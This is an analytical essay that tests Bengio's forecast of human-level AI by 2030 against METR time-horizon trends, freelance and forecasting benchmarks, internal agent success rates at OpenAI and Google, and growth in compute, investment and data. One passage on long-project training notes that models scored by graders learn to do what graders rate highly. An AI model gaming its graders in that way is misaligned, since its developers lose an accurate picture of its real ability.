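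METR prefers an exponential curve to an S-curve, which would eventually level off, because it has seen no sign of growth slowing. But the early part of an S-curve also looks exponential, and METR notes that tiny differences in the data can then produce very different estimates of where it will level off. The measurements therefore can't rule out a plateau at, say, 500-hour tasks. Any argument that a plateau isn't imminent has to rest on what drives the growth, especially computing power and money.

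### Bengio's five years, recalculated

In early 2025 the best models had a 50% horizon of about one hour. Reaching a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, would take 7.4 doublings. If each doubling takes seven months, that would take 52 months, until the middle of 2029. In general, the number of months needed to reach a target horizon is d × log₂(target ÷ present horizon), where d is the doubling time in months.

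Kwa and colleagues also gave mid-2029 as their central estimate, with an 80% interval about two years wide. They write in their summary that, if the results generalise to real software work, AI will be able to automate many month-long software tasks “within 5 years”. Bengio probably took the five years on his slide from that summary. If so, he used “human level” for what the paper described only as the ability to automate many month-long software tasks.

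On that schedule, starting from one hour in February 2025 and doubling every seven months, the horizon would have reached 16 hours in about June 2027. Mythos Preview reached 16 hours in April 2026, about 14 months early. Repeating the calculation from Mythos Preview gives much shorter waits. The table also includes the 80% horizon, because Kwa and colleagues found that it grew at almost exactly the same rate as the 50% horizon.

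| Starting point, spring 2026 | Target | Months at 7 per doubling | At 4.3 | At 3.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 hours (50% success) | Working month (167 hours) | 24 | 15 | 12 |
| 16 hours (50% success) | Working year (2,000 hours) | 49 | 30 | 25 |
| 3.1 hours (80% success) | Working month | 40 | 25 | 21 |
| 3.1 hours (80% success) | Working year | 65 | 40 | 34 |

At the recent rates, AI would have an even chance of completing a month-long software task between April and July 2027, and a year-long one in 2028. Requiring 80% success would delay these dates by 2.4 doublings, or eight to 17 months depending on the rate.

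Bengio's five years end in October 2030, 54 months after Mythos Preview. Only one of the 12 combinations in the table takes longer than that, a working year at 80% success and the slowest rate. For AI to miss even a month-long horizon at 50% success by then, the doubling time would have to rise above 16 months, more than twice the average since 2019. That could happen if investment collapsed or the method stopped producing improvements, but a slowdown to the old trend wouldn't be enough. A working year at 50% needs a doubling at least every 7.7 months, so a much smaller slowdown would be enough to miss it.

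### No particular length is "human level"

Treating a month, a year or any other length of task as human level is still an assumption.

Kwa and colleagues chose a month for two reasons. The AI researcher Richard Ngo had argued that an AI which outperformed most knowledgeable people given a month for each task would have to surpass humans at work such as founding companies and making scientific discoveries. A month is also roughly how long a new employee takes to settle in and become useful, so an AI with that horizon might be able to pick up the background knowledge a job requires. But Ngo was writing about tasks in general, and Kwa and colleagues say in a footnote that their forecast is only for software tasks, so his conclusion should not be applied to their forecast.

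By the same formula, METR's human contractors, who were paid for up to eight hours on each task, had a 50% horizon of only about an hour and a half. By that standard, AI passed human level in 2025. Kwa and colleagues reasonably consider the figure too low, because the payment scheme encouraged contractors to give up early and move on to a task they could finish. The same people would have had a different horizon under a different scheme, so their score isn't a natural threshold for human-level AI.

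At the other extreme, an AI that could do everything people can do might have an infinite time horizon. People complete projects that take decades, usually by dividing them up, keeping notes and correcting their course. An AI that had fully mastered those skills might be no more likely to fail in the tenth year than in the first. An exponential curve never reaches infinity, so if such an AI is possible, the trend must at some point become faster than exponential. Kwa and colleagues mention this possibility, but nobody knows at what task length it would start to matter, and a system could be extremely useful well before reaching that length.

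The scale also depends on which people are timed. METR's tasks need little background, and its contractors start them with no prior context. Kwa and colleagues found that, on a handful of real problems from one of METR's own code repositories, contractors took five to 18 times as long as the regular maintainers. One repair that took a maintainer five minutes took a contractor 81. The AI's results matched what the contractors' times would predict, but were worse than the maintainers' times would predict.

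If that ratio held everywhere, Mythos Preview's 16 hours would equal between 53 minutes and a little over three hours of an experienced employee's work. The dates in the table would be 2.3 to 4.2 doublings later, or eight to 15 months at the fastest rate. This correction is fair for the short jobs that fill most working days, but it is probably too large for long tasks, because a contractor who spends a month on a project has time to learn what the maintainers know.

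### What survives the statistical objections

Long tasks are the most important part of the scale and the worst measured. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January 2026 suite, and the lengths of the other 26 are estimates. Nguyen and Fithian report that METR used an expert's estimate for 29% of the tasks in the whole suite because it had no valid timings for them.

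Even with perfect timings, a suite can pin down a model's horizon only if it contains enough tasks that the model fails. If a model passes nearly everything up to 20 hours and the suite has hardly any longer tasks, the results would look much the same whether its true horizon was 30 hours or 200. This was already a problem by the start of 2026, when METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described the expanded suite as nearly saturated. In January, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, published a forecast for the end of 2026, which she had found too low by March. Her *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval for Opus 4.5, released less than three months earlier, was only about three to 12 hours.

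METR therefore warns that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable, so Mythos Preview's figure is a minimum. In June, METR (2026) ran the next model in the series, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit. It judged the model roughly on trend, partly from a little extra information supplied by Anthropic. By the autumn, METR (2026) was calling Claude Mythos 5.2 a “substantial step” above an earlier model on tasks with checkable results. It based this mainly on one task about training a small language model quickly, together with a questionnaire and an interview at Anthropic. These are sensible judgements by people who know the models well, but they can't be plotted on a curve as the 2025 measurements could.

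An error in the level of the horizon matters much less to Bengio's argument than an error in its growth rate. Opus 4.6's wide interval spans only 3.6 doublings from end to end, or 13 months of growth at the November rate. Kwa and colleagues were also more confident in the slope than in any single model's horizon, with good reason. If a suite happens to contain unusually easy tasks, every model's horizon comes out too long, which raises the whole trend line without making it steeper.

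*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested this by reworking METR's data to allow for uncertainty in the human times. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. Taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by between 28% and 47%, because successful times understate the difficulty of a task that half of the people who try it fail. The doubling times were much more stable, changing by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so it would shift the dates in the table by four to eight months.

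Only errors that grow or shrink with the length of the task can distort the slope. Kwa and colleagues found such an error when they applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, a set of real repairs to public software. Horizons there appeared to double about every 70 days, roughly twice as fast as on METR's own tasks over the same period. The people who estimated how long the repairs take had underestimated the easiest ones. This made the weaker models, which could do only the easy repairs, look worse than they were, so later progress looked faster.

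METR's own data could contain a similar error, and ErnestScribbler describes one that outsiders can't test for. If METR gave its harder tasks to its better contractors, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short. That would understate the horizons of recent models, which are the ones that succeed at hard tasks. The true growth would then be faster than METR reports, which would make Bengio's forecast look too cautious.

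Nguyen and Fithian question whether each doubling of the time horizon represents the same amount of progress. METR assumes that a task's difficulty for AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Nguyen and Fithian replaced the line with a flexible curve, fitted to the results and shared by all 26 AIs in the data. The curve is nearly flat between about two and 30 minutes, so a 20-minute task is hardly more difficult for an AI than a three-minute one. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains and look identical on METR's chart. Their model also predicted results on new tasks better than METR's did, on all 12 measures they tried.

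This doesn't undermine the recent doubling times, because growth has been just as fast above the easy range. The 4.3-month figure includes GPT-4 and other models that were still moving through that range, but later models show the same pace. On the January suite, Claude Sonnet 3.7 had a horizon of 60 minutes in February 2025, and Opus 4.5 had one of 320 minutes that November. That is 2.4 doublings in nine months, or one every 3.7 months, all in the range where Nguyen and Fithian find that METR's straight line fits well. The exact rate is very uncertain, because there are only two models and both have wide intervals, but the comparison does show that the fast pace isn't just an effect of easy tasks.

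Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth either. Their model also gives each AI an overall ability score, based on which tasks it passes and how hard those tasks were for other AIs. Once rescaled, these scores match METR's horizons almost perfectly. So METR's line is a good record of steadily rising ability at software tasks, even where the conversion of that ability into hours is doubtful.

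Extrapolating to a month or a year depends on this conversion. The longest tasks in METR's January suite took about 30 hours, and Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why the relationship between task length and difficulty should stay the same beyond that. Difficulty could level off again at two days, perhaps because an AI that can organise two days' work can also organise two months' work. Horizons would then rise sharply without much gain in ability. Difficulty could also rise faster with length, for example because long projects depend on remembering decisions made weeks ago. If each doubling in length beyond 16 hours were twice as hard as the doublings below 16 hours, the step to a working month would take about 24 months at the November rate instead of 12, and the step to a working year would take 50.

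That would still put both before October 2030. The premise can hold despite quite large statistical errors, because Bengio's five years left a wide margin and AI has used little of it. The more serious doubts concern the kind of task. Models did badly on METR's newer tests of judgement, and Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google are dozens of times shorter than extrapolations of METR's chart imply.

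## Whether skill at checkable tasks carries over to most mental work

METR built its curve mostly from tasks that a program can score. Bengio's argument also depends on skill at these tasks carrying over to other work, such as advising a client, editing a book or deciding which product to drop. The newsletter Understanding AI points out that benchmark tasks are usually well defined, self-contained and easy to verify, and plenty of paid work is none of these. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* calls many of METR's tasks extremely unrealistic for similar reasons, although Kwa and colleagues had themselves listed the ways the tasks differ from real work.

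### Why fast feedback matters

In reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error training behind the recent gains in coding and mathematics, a model attempts the same problem many times and a program scores each attempt. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters to make the steps in the better attempts more likely. Coding problems with good tests are ideal for this because computers can score thousands of attempts in the time a person needs to read one.

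Choosing a research direction is hard to treat as a checkable task, as Newsroom America notes in its summary of an MIT Technology Review article. The result may take years and depends partly on luck. If one way of choosing projects succeeds 55% of the time and another 50%, telling them apart by the usual statistical standards takes about 1,600 trials of each. No research group starts 3,200 projects, though a developer can run that many coding attempts in about an hour.

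Long projects are also hard to train on, because when a six-month project fails, the outcome alone doesn't show which of several thousand decisions was to blame. Developers can have people or other models score the individual steps, but then the model learns to do what graders score highly, which may not be what makes a project succeed. Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to verify.

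Even if no general planning skill carries over, AI could still improve at other work, because developers can build training for one field at a time, for instance by hiring lawyers to write and grade legal problems. Bengio's conclusion could come true that way, but this approach would cost more and would work only where experts roughly agree on what counts as good work.

### Mathematics, freelance work and forecasting

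The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is the most famous AI result of 2026. Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's own community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof is weaker evidence than it seems that skill at checkable tasks carries over to most mental work, because hardly any human activity is more checkable than mathematics written in Lean.

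Although a finished proof can be checked, a mathematician looking for one has to guess which intermediate results are worth proving, and may learn only much later that a guess was bad. So the proof suggests that training on short checkable problems can produce skill at very long ones. Marcus objects that Alpöge guided Claude for months, but AI had less help with some other results. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted a standard assumption about how long a basic logic problem takes to solve, and an internal Claude model found the core algorithm with no human input.

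A proof checker also accepts any correct proof, whether clumsy or elegant. A version of the Riemann proof posted five days later needed only 76,000 lines, about 220 times fewer than the earlier one. Michael Rubinstein's computer checks confirmed both versions, but Lean can't measure which one would teach another mathematician more.

Freelance work is better evidence, because people judge the results. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) collected 240 projects that freelancers had been paid to do, such as product animations, architectural drawings and small games. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on six of the 240 projects (2.5%).

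By November 2026 the top score had reached 41.3%, or about 99 projects, which Anthropic reported for Claude Fable 5.2 in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored about half that. The rise is hard to explain if progress is confined to checkable work, because nobody can write an automatic test for a good product animation. It is unclear whether the skill carried over from coding or developers trained their models on design work directly. The index also leaves out projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team.

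The same model did worse on ordinary office work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch AI tried six models on real tasks from its own staff and that none met the standard it expects of an employee. One likely reason is that a freelance brief contains most of what the freelancer needs to know, while an employer expects staff to remember past decisions and feedback on earlier drafts.

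Forecasting is closer to pure judgement, because forecasters have to weigh conflicting reports and decide how much a precedent matters without rules for doing either. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie. In spring 2025 they had led by about 20 points.

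But every forecasting question eventually gets an answer, and developers can test a model on thousands of old questions whose answers came after its training data ended. The near-tie therefore supports the narrower claim that AI can learn judgement where people have scored past judgements. Few managers or teachers have kept a scored record of their decisions suitable for training a model.

### METR's tests of judgement

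For their November update, Kinniment and colleagues gave models some tasks that METR can score only by judgment. In one, models designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers rated them. This is a good test of taste, because an evaluation can run perfectly and still measure nothing worth knowing. The researchers considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

METR's rating of models on this task rose from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for Opus 5.5. None of the designs was useful, so a model can presumably clear the bar without producing a useful one.

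In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR (2026) had used a dataset of this kind, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, when it tested Opus 5.5 in September. The dataset consists of arguments that people have already rated. If models are graded on agreement with those ratings, a model would lose marks for unusual but sound opinions as well as for bad reasoning, so a low score is a little ambiguous.

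METR had noticed similar weaknesses before. In June, Claude Mythos 5 solved some software tasks that no public model METR had tried could solve. On a more open-ended research task, though, METR saw it choose poor measures of success and prioritize the wrong information. In a progress report from the same month, METR (2026) describes agents finishing software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided progress was easy to verify. The agents were much weaker at strategic judgement and at anticipating an adversary.

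These results are good evidence that judgement lags behind coding, but they don't establish by how much. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, notes that METR has only a few judgement tasks and mostly estimated the human times in its new suite. Judgement is still improving, having moved from clearly below a bar to borderline above it in a year. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

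A test from December is evidence that AI has some research taste. In P-Zero Research's TasteVal, a model chooses experiments for eight AI research problems, and the same coding agent carries out every proposal, so that only the choices differ. Opus 5.5 matched the best human result with about 43% of the experimental resources, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Matches Best Human Baseline Using About 43% of Resources* (2026). But a coding agent can run these experiments straight away, and such fast feedback makes choosing the next experiment much easier to practise than choosing what to work on for two years.

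### What OpenAI and Google see in their own work

AI companies can also watch their agents do real jobs. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's coding agents finish research tasks without human help. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), the estimated success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% for writing inference and serving code, which runs a finished model for its users.

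Checkability alone doesn't seem to explain this pattern, since developers can test serving code, while watching a training run for signs of trouble takes some judgement. A more likely explanation is that serving code has to fit into a large private system that the agent didn't build and knows little about.

The estimates by task length are the most useful for forecasting. The last two rows below apply METR's time-horizon formula to OpenAI's figures. They assume that every task in a band takes the band's geometric midpoint (2.8 and 5.7 hours).

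| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success without help, tasks of 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success without help, tasks of 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

Two months before, OpenAI had announced that it had an automated "research intern". OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), an earlier report in the same series, defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition includes no success rate, so an agent that finishes only a third of day-long tasks alone can meet it, even though most employers would not keep a human intern who was that unreliable.

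AI agents complete many more tasks with human help. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents had needed at least one human intervention in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully. If that was still true in October, agents with occasional help were finishing at least 70% of such tasks, twice the unaided figure. The estimate is rough because OpenAI changed its method between the reports and, as The Rundown AI points out, the September charts left out tasks with uncertain outcomes.

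Google has published less, but its account is similar. According to *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), its safety report on the model of that name, AI is automating some parts of AI research while humans remain involved.

### Naam's ratios of 33 and 41

Naam, an author and investor, compares benchmarks with the two companies' data. He takes a model's score on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, which combines many benchmarks into one score, and converts it into an expected METR horizon. He then works out the length of task at which the company's own agents succeed 80% of the time, and divides the expected horizon by that length.

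Faisal reports Naam's internal horizons as about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. The table above shows the same 16 minutes, calculated from just two of OpenAI's figures. Naam finds that the benchmark-based horizons are 41 times longer than Google's internal horizon and 33 times longer than OpenAI's, or roughly six and nine hours.

Those ratios compare each company's internal work with the benchmark scores of matching models. Naam also reconstructs a benchmark-based horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model available anywhere on 1 September. Using that horizon raises the ratios to 133 for OpenAI and 177 for Google. The first, lower ratios are fairer, because Google's engineers shouldn't be expected to get Anthropic's results from a Google model.

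Even the lower ratios partly reflect different ways of measuring time. OpenAI's hours are presumably how long its own researchers would need, whereas METR times outsiders. If outsiders were five to 18 times slower at OpenAI too, as they were on METR's own repairs, this difference alone would reduce the ratio of 33 to between about two and seven.

The definition of success differs too. METR counts a task as a success if the final result passes, but OpenAI counts only tasks finished without intervention, and a researcher may step in after changing their mind or to save time. Some of the assigned tasks may also be impossible. Naam replies to this objection in an addendum. Impossible tasks would greatly shorten an 80% horizon. If 15% of OpenAI's tasks were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the others to reach 80% overall, and the table's method would give a horizon of 33 minutes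 for the possible tasks, compared with 16 minutes for all tasks.

Both internal horizons also fall between two and 30 minutes, a range in which Nguyen and Fithian found that METR's longer tasks are barely harder than its shorter ones. If the same is true of real work, a small gain in ability could move Google's horizon from nine minutes to 30 and cut its ratio from 41 to 12. There is also likely to be an error in the opposite direction, because researchers probably give agents the tasks they expect them to manage, which would make the internal success rates higher than on a random sample of the researchers' work.

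None of this removes the gap, and OpenAI acknowledges that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original suite. But a ratio of 33 is only about five doublings, or about 18 months at METR's latest rate. If AI performance on real work followed the same trend 18 months behind, the delay could still fit within Bengio's forecast.

Naam's more serious claim is therefore that real work isn't following the trend. He finds that OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the METR chart would predict. The table also shows slow growth at 80%, where the horizon would take about 18 months to double. At 50%, however, it doubled about every five months, not far from METR's rate.

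The 50% figure is more trustworthy because OpenAI's agents succeeded about half the time on tasks of two to four hours, so the 50% horizon is close to the data. The 80% horizon requires extending the curve down to 15-minute tasks. If the March success rate on the longer tasks had been 11% instead of 13%, the 80% horizon for March would have been 22 minutes, and it would seem to have shrunk by October. The 50% horizon would have changed only from 51 minutes to 66. OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed what they assign to agents, so neither rate measures ability alone.

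An agent with a 16-minute horizon at 80% success needs a little over nine doublings to reach a working month. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, it would get there in mid-2029. If each takes five months, it would get there in the late summer of 2030, just inside Bengio's window, and if each takes 18 months, in about 2040.

### Whether current methods lack something

LeCun and others object that today's systems lack something general intelligence needs and that more training won't supply it. In talks in 2023, LeCun put the objection mathematically. A language model writes one word at a time, and if it has a small chance *e* of going wrong at each word, its chance of still being right after *n* words is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. If *e* is one in a thousand, a 10,000-word answer would be correct about once in 22,000 attempts.

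The formula assumes that a model can never recover from a mistake, but reasoning models do, at least when they have some way to check their work. Some have produced correct proofs far longer than 10,000 words, so that version of the objection has failed. Critics also said that language models couldn't plan or explore unfamiliar environments, and both claims have looked much weaker since o1's results on Blocksworld and GPT-6 Astra's on ARC-AGI-3.

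The missing ingredient is more plausibly the ability to learn on the job. A model's adjustable numbers normally stay fixed after training. An agent can keep notes and reread them, but it doesn't get better at a job by doing it for six months, as a new employee does. Patel, Karpathy, and Khoja and Hiscott all stressed this gap.

The evidence from 2026 fits this objection fairly well. AI did best at theorems, freelance briefs and forecasting questions, where most of what a worker needs is public or comes with the task. It did worse in Epoch's office and on OpenAI's serving code, where much of the necessary knowledge is in colleagues' heads. If this is the main obstacle, more checkable training problems won't remove it, but one good method for lasting memory could improve results across many occupations.

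LeCun's candidate for what AI lacks, a model of the physical world, matters a great deal for robots but less for Bengio's claim. Some desk work requires it too, since an architect has to know whether people can carry a sofa up the stairs. The Remote Labor Index includes architectural and product design, so its rising scores are modest evidence that models can learn some of this from text and images.

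Several things that critics said language models lacked appeared within a year or two of the criticism, usually without a completely new kind of system. This is a good reason to doubt claims that language models will *never* do something, but a weaker reason to expect lasting memory by 2030. The gaps that closed fastest were mostly ones where developers could score attempts automatically, whereas it takes months to find out whether an agent has learned a job.

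### How many tasks make "most"

Bengio's conclusion could hold even if AI's abilities were uneven, because "most" allows many failures. Suppose a share *c* of all mental work is checkable, and AI beats the median person at 95% of that work but at only 20% of the rest. AI then beats the median person at 0.95*c* + 0.2(1 − *c*) of all mental work, which is more than half if *c* is above 40%. If the 20% were 40% instead, *c* would only have to be just over 18%.

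Nobody knows what *c* is, and its value depends on how one counts tasks. If programming is divided into 50 tasks and management into five, an AI that can only program would count as doing most of them. Weighting tasks by working hours avoids this problem but leaves out the mental work people do outside their jobs. Weighting by pay makes an hour of a surgeon's judgement count for many hours of a clerk's. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* makes the related point that no measure of AI ability has equal units, as a thermometer does. An overall score of 60 on some index therefore can't settle whether AI can do most mental work.

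The choice of people to compare AI with matters as much as the choice of tasks. METR compared AI with researchers who design evaluations professionally, and most adults couldn't design a useful evaluation either. OpenAI's agents fail at more than half of tasks that the median adult couldn't begin, and the Remote Labor Index compares AI with paid professionals. These results are good evidence that neither TED-AI nor LEAP's version of AGI has arrived, but poor evidence against AI surpassing most individuals at most tasks. If evaluators compared Fable 5.2's work on the freelance projects with an average person's attempts, it would surely score well above 41%.

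That advantage largely disappears when AI is compared with people doing their own jobs. A deputy head who has drawn up a school's timetable for ten years knows which teachers can't share a room, while the median adult knows nothing about that timetable. People spend most of their working hours on tasks they know this well. By that standard, whether AI surpasses most individuals by 2030 depends much more on whether developers find a way for it to learn on the job than on further progress in mathematics and coding.

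## Whether computing power, money and data will keep growing

Bengio's forecast also assumes that developers keep getting more chips, money and data. At Davos, he added the proviso "unless we hit a wall". The 2026 figures don't point to a wall before 2030, but they suggest computing power will grow more slowly towards the end of the decade.

### Computing power and software

Developers can improve a model by training it with more computing power or better software, which here means better algorithms and data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* combines the two as "effective compute", the computing power multiplied by the efficiency gain from software. If a developer uses five times as much computing power and better software makes training ten times as efficient, effective compute rises 50-fold.

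The growth rates below come from that article and from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), updated in November.

| Input | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Computing power used to train a leading language model | 5× |
| Cost of that training | 3.5× |
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.49× |
| Computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× |
| Software (algorithms and data together) | About 10×, with an 80% range of 2× to 50× |

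The first three rows are consistent, because 3.5 × 1.49 is about 5.2. Measured in doublings, about three quarters of the growth in training compute comes from spending more and the rest from better chips.

The software figure is much less certain. Researchers estimate it by comparing models that reach the same ability with different amounts of computing power, and companies rarely publish those amounts. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates in which the computing power needed for a given result halves every six to eight months, a gain of about 3× to 4× a year. Epoch AI's guess is higher, partly because Epoch AI tries to include the later stages of training. There is no separate rate for data, though Epoch AI thinks better data accounts for most of the software gain.

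Measured in doublings, computing power supplies about 40% of the growth in effective compute if software improves 10× a year, and about 60% if it improves 3× a year.

### Chips and electricity

Training runs have been growing twice as fast as the supply of new chips. That can continue only while the leading companies take a rising share of the world's chips. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic together had 15–20% of the AI computing power in operation at the end of 2025. OpenAI's computing power was growing about fourfold a year, while the world's total was growing about threefold.

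If both companies quadruple their computing power every year and the world's total triples, they will need every AI chip in existence by 2031 or 2032. If the total grows only 2.5-fold a year, as chip sales have recently, they will need every chip in the second half of 2029. In either case, they will run out of available chips sooner, because Google, Meta and others won't give up all of theirs.

Chip supply is hard to speed up. Wiblin says in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, a podcast episode recorded in July, that the number of machines that print advanced chips is growing by only about 20% a year. AI chip production has grown faster partly because manufacturers have moved capacity away from phones, games and ordinary computers. The shortage has already raised prices, and renting an H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022, cost 50% more in July than in December. Epoch AI sees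 some signs that growth in new capacity is slowing further, but the signs aren't statistically significant and may reflect a lull between chip generations.

Electricity looks less likely to be the first limit. The power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, and developers can build a gigawatt-scale site in about two years. However, they need land that already has a large grid connection, and such land is scarce.

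Construction plans still suggest a period of slower growth. In June, Epoch AI listed the largest sites planned up to early 2028, measured in H100 equivalents. The record for a single site was due to rise from 1.1 million in July 2026 to 3.7 million in January 2028, with no new record for 15 months in between. At that rate, the record would double about every ten months, compared with every seven since August 2024. The list probably understates growth, since by November Epoch AI already put the largest site at 1.5 million.

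### Investment and revenue

The big cloud companies' capital spending has been growing by about 70% a year. With chips improving by 49% a year, the companies can buy about 2.5 times as much new computing power each year as the year before, which matches the growth in chip sales. Epoch AI expected total AI capital spending to approach $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of the world economy. Four more years of 70% growth would bring it to about $8 trillion in 2030. Even at that rate, training runs couldn't keep growing fivefold a year once the leading companies had most of the chips.

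Investors have been willing to lend so far. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt raised for Anthropic's expansion, most of it before the company's revenue jumped. Broadcom and Google, which benefit when Anthropic uses more of Google's chips, guaranteed much of this debt. Lenders also supplied $4.5 billion without a guarantee from Broadcom, but they saw enough risk to charge 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% for most of the guaranteed chip debt.

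Revenue has grown even faster. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue rose from an annual rate of $30 billion at the start of 2026 to $105 billion in August. Anthropic accounted for about $65 billion of that. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, which is about $40 billion a year. Its revenue now covers these costs, so a sudden collapse in spending is less likely than it was a year ago.

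The Information takes the opposite view, that capital is now the main bottleneck, and cites a possible cost of nearly $7 trillion for the data centres needed by 2030. If spending grew 70% a year from 2027 to 2030, it would total about $18 trillion. Growth in AI spending would therefore slow a great deal even if investors provided the full $7 trillion.

Revenue can't grow like this for long either. You and Bye point out that if it tripled every year, it would match the size of today's world economy in about six years. Either growth will slow before then or AI will already have transformed the economy. Bengio's forecast needs only four more years, so money could last for most of that time but run short near the end.

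### Data and trial-and-error training

The supply of human-written text is limited, and developers have already used a large part of what is online. They now filter it more carefully, use models to write new training material, and pay for problems and practice environments in which a program can score the result. OpenAI and Anthropic each spend billions of dollars on data. Epoch AI notes that abilities improved during 2025 without much growth in training computing power, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. A lack of data therefore seems unlikely to limit progress in mathematics and code soon, though it could still limit progress on work that is harder to check.

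Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* argued in late 2025 that trial-and-error training (reinforcement learning) had produced large gains with little computing power only because developers had done almost no such training before. In OpenAI's charts, 100 times as much of this training raised a model's score on a mathematics competition from about 33% to 66%, while letting the model think for 100 times as long raised it from about 20% to 80%.

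Such poor returns hardly mattered while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of the bill. If the first stage of training, on text, costs 1, each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning changes the total like this:

| Cost of reinforcement learning | Total training cost | Increase in the total |
|---|---|---|
| From 0.01 to 0.1 | From 1.01 to 1.1 | 1.09× |
| From 0.1 to 1 | From 1.1 to 2 | 1.8× |
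| From 1 to 10 | From 2 to 11 | 5.5× |

Ord thought xAI had already made the two stages equal in 2025 and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably close behind. That left room for perhaps one or two more jumps. After that, most gains would have to come from running models for longer on each task, which costs more money every time someone uses them. If the fast pace since 2024 came mainly from this one-time shift in spending, progress should slow once the shift is complete.

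By November 2026, neither METR's latest doubling time nor Epoch AI's index of abilities showed the slowdown. The index had risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models, compared with six points a year for models without reasoning training.

One reason is that developers went back to making the first stage bigger, which Ord had described as stalled. Wiblin attributes Claude Mythos Preview's jump in ability to a new training run for a model rumoured to be about five times the size of its predecessor. On Anthropic's own index, that model brought six months of progress in three months, and then the pace returned to normal. Running costs also haven't risen as Ord feared. Wiblin cites an analysis by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, which found that agents' costs have stayed at around 3% of what a person would cost for the tasks they complete, even as those tasks got longer.

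Ord's arithmetic still holds. The boost may be fading while something else, possibly AI's help with research, makes up for it. According to Globaia, METR ruled out faster growth in training computing power as a cause of the recent speed-up at Anthropic and attributed most of the speed-up to AI's help.

Developers have other one-time gains left. They can take a larger share of the world's chips, or let an agent think roughly 30 times longer before it costs as much as a person. Each of these will run out too, so the fast pace depends on finding another in time, as developers did in 2026.

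### If computing power grew half as fast

Suppose that from the start of 2027, training computing power takes twice as long to double, so its yearly growth falls from 5× to about 2.2×. The resulting delay would depend mainly on what happens to software.

If each doubling of effective compute brings the same amount of progress, progress per year is proportional to ln *C* + ln *S*, where *C* and *S* are the yearly growth factors of computing power and software. With *C* = 5 and *S* = 10, the sum is 3.91. Halving ln *C* reduces the sum to 3.11. If the slowdown takes effect at once and AI's help with research doesn't change the pace, the remaining wait becomes 1.26 times as long (3.91 ÷ 3.11).

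At METR's latest rate, AI would reach an 80% chance of completing a year-long software task in about February 2029. The last column shows a harder threshold that would otherwise arrive in January 2032.

| What happens to software | Remaining wait | Due February 2029 | Due January 2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps improving 10× a year | 26% longer | August 2029 | April 2033 |
| Keeps improving 3× a year | 42% longer | December 2029 | February 2034 |
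| Its growth also halves | Twice as long | March 2031 | January 2037 |

If software keeps improving at the same pace, the first threshold is reached six to 11 months late, but still before October 2030, when Bengio's five years end. If software progress slows too, the threshold is reached five months after that date.

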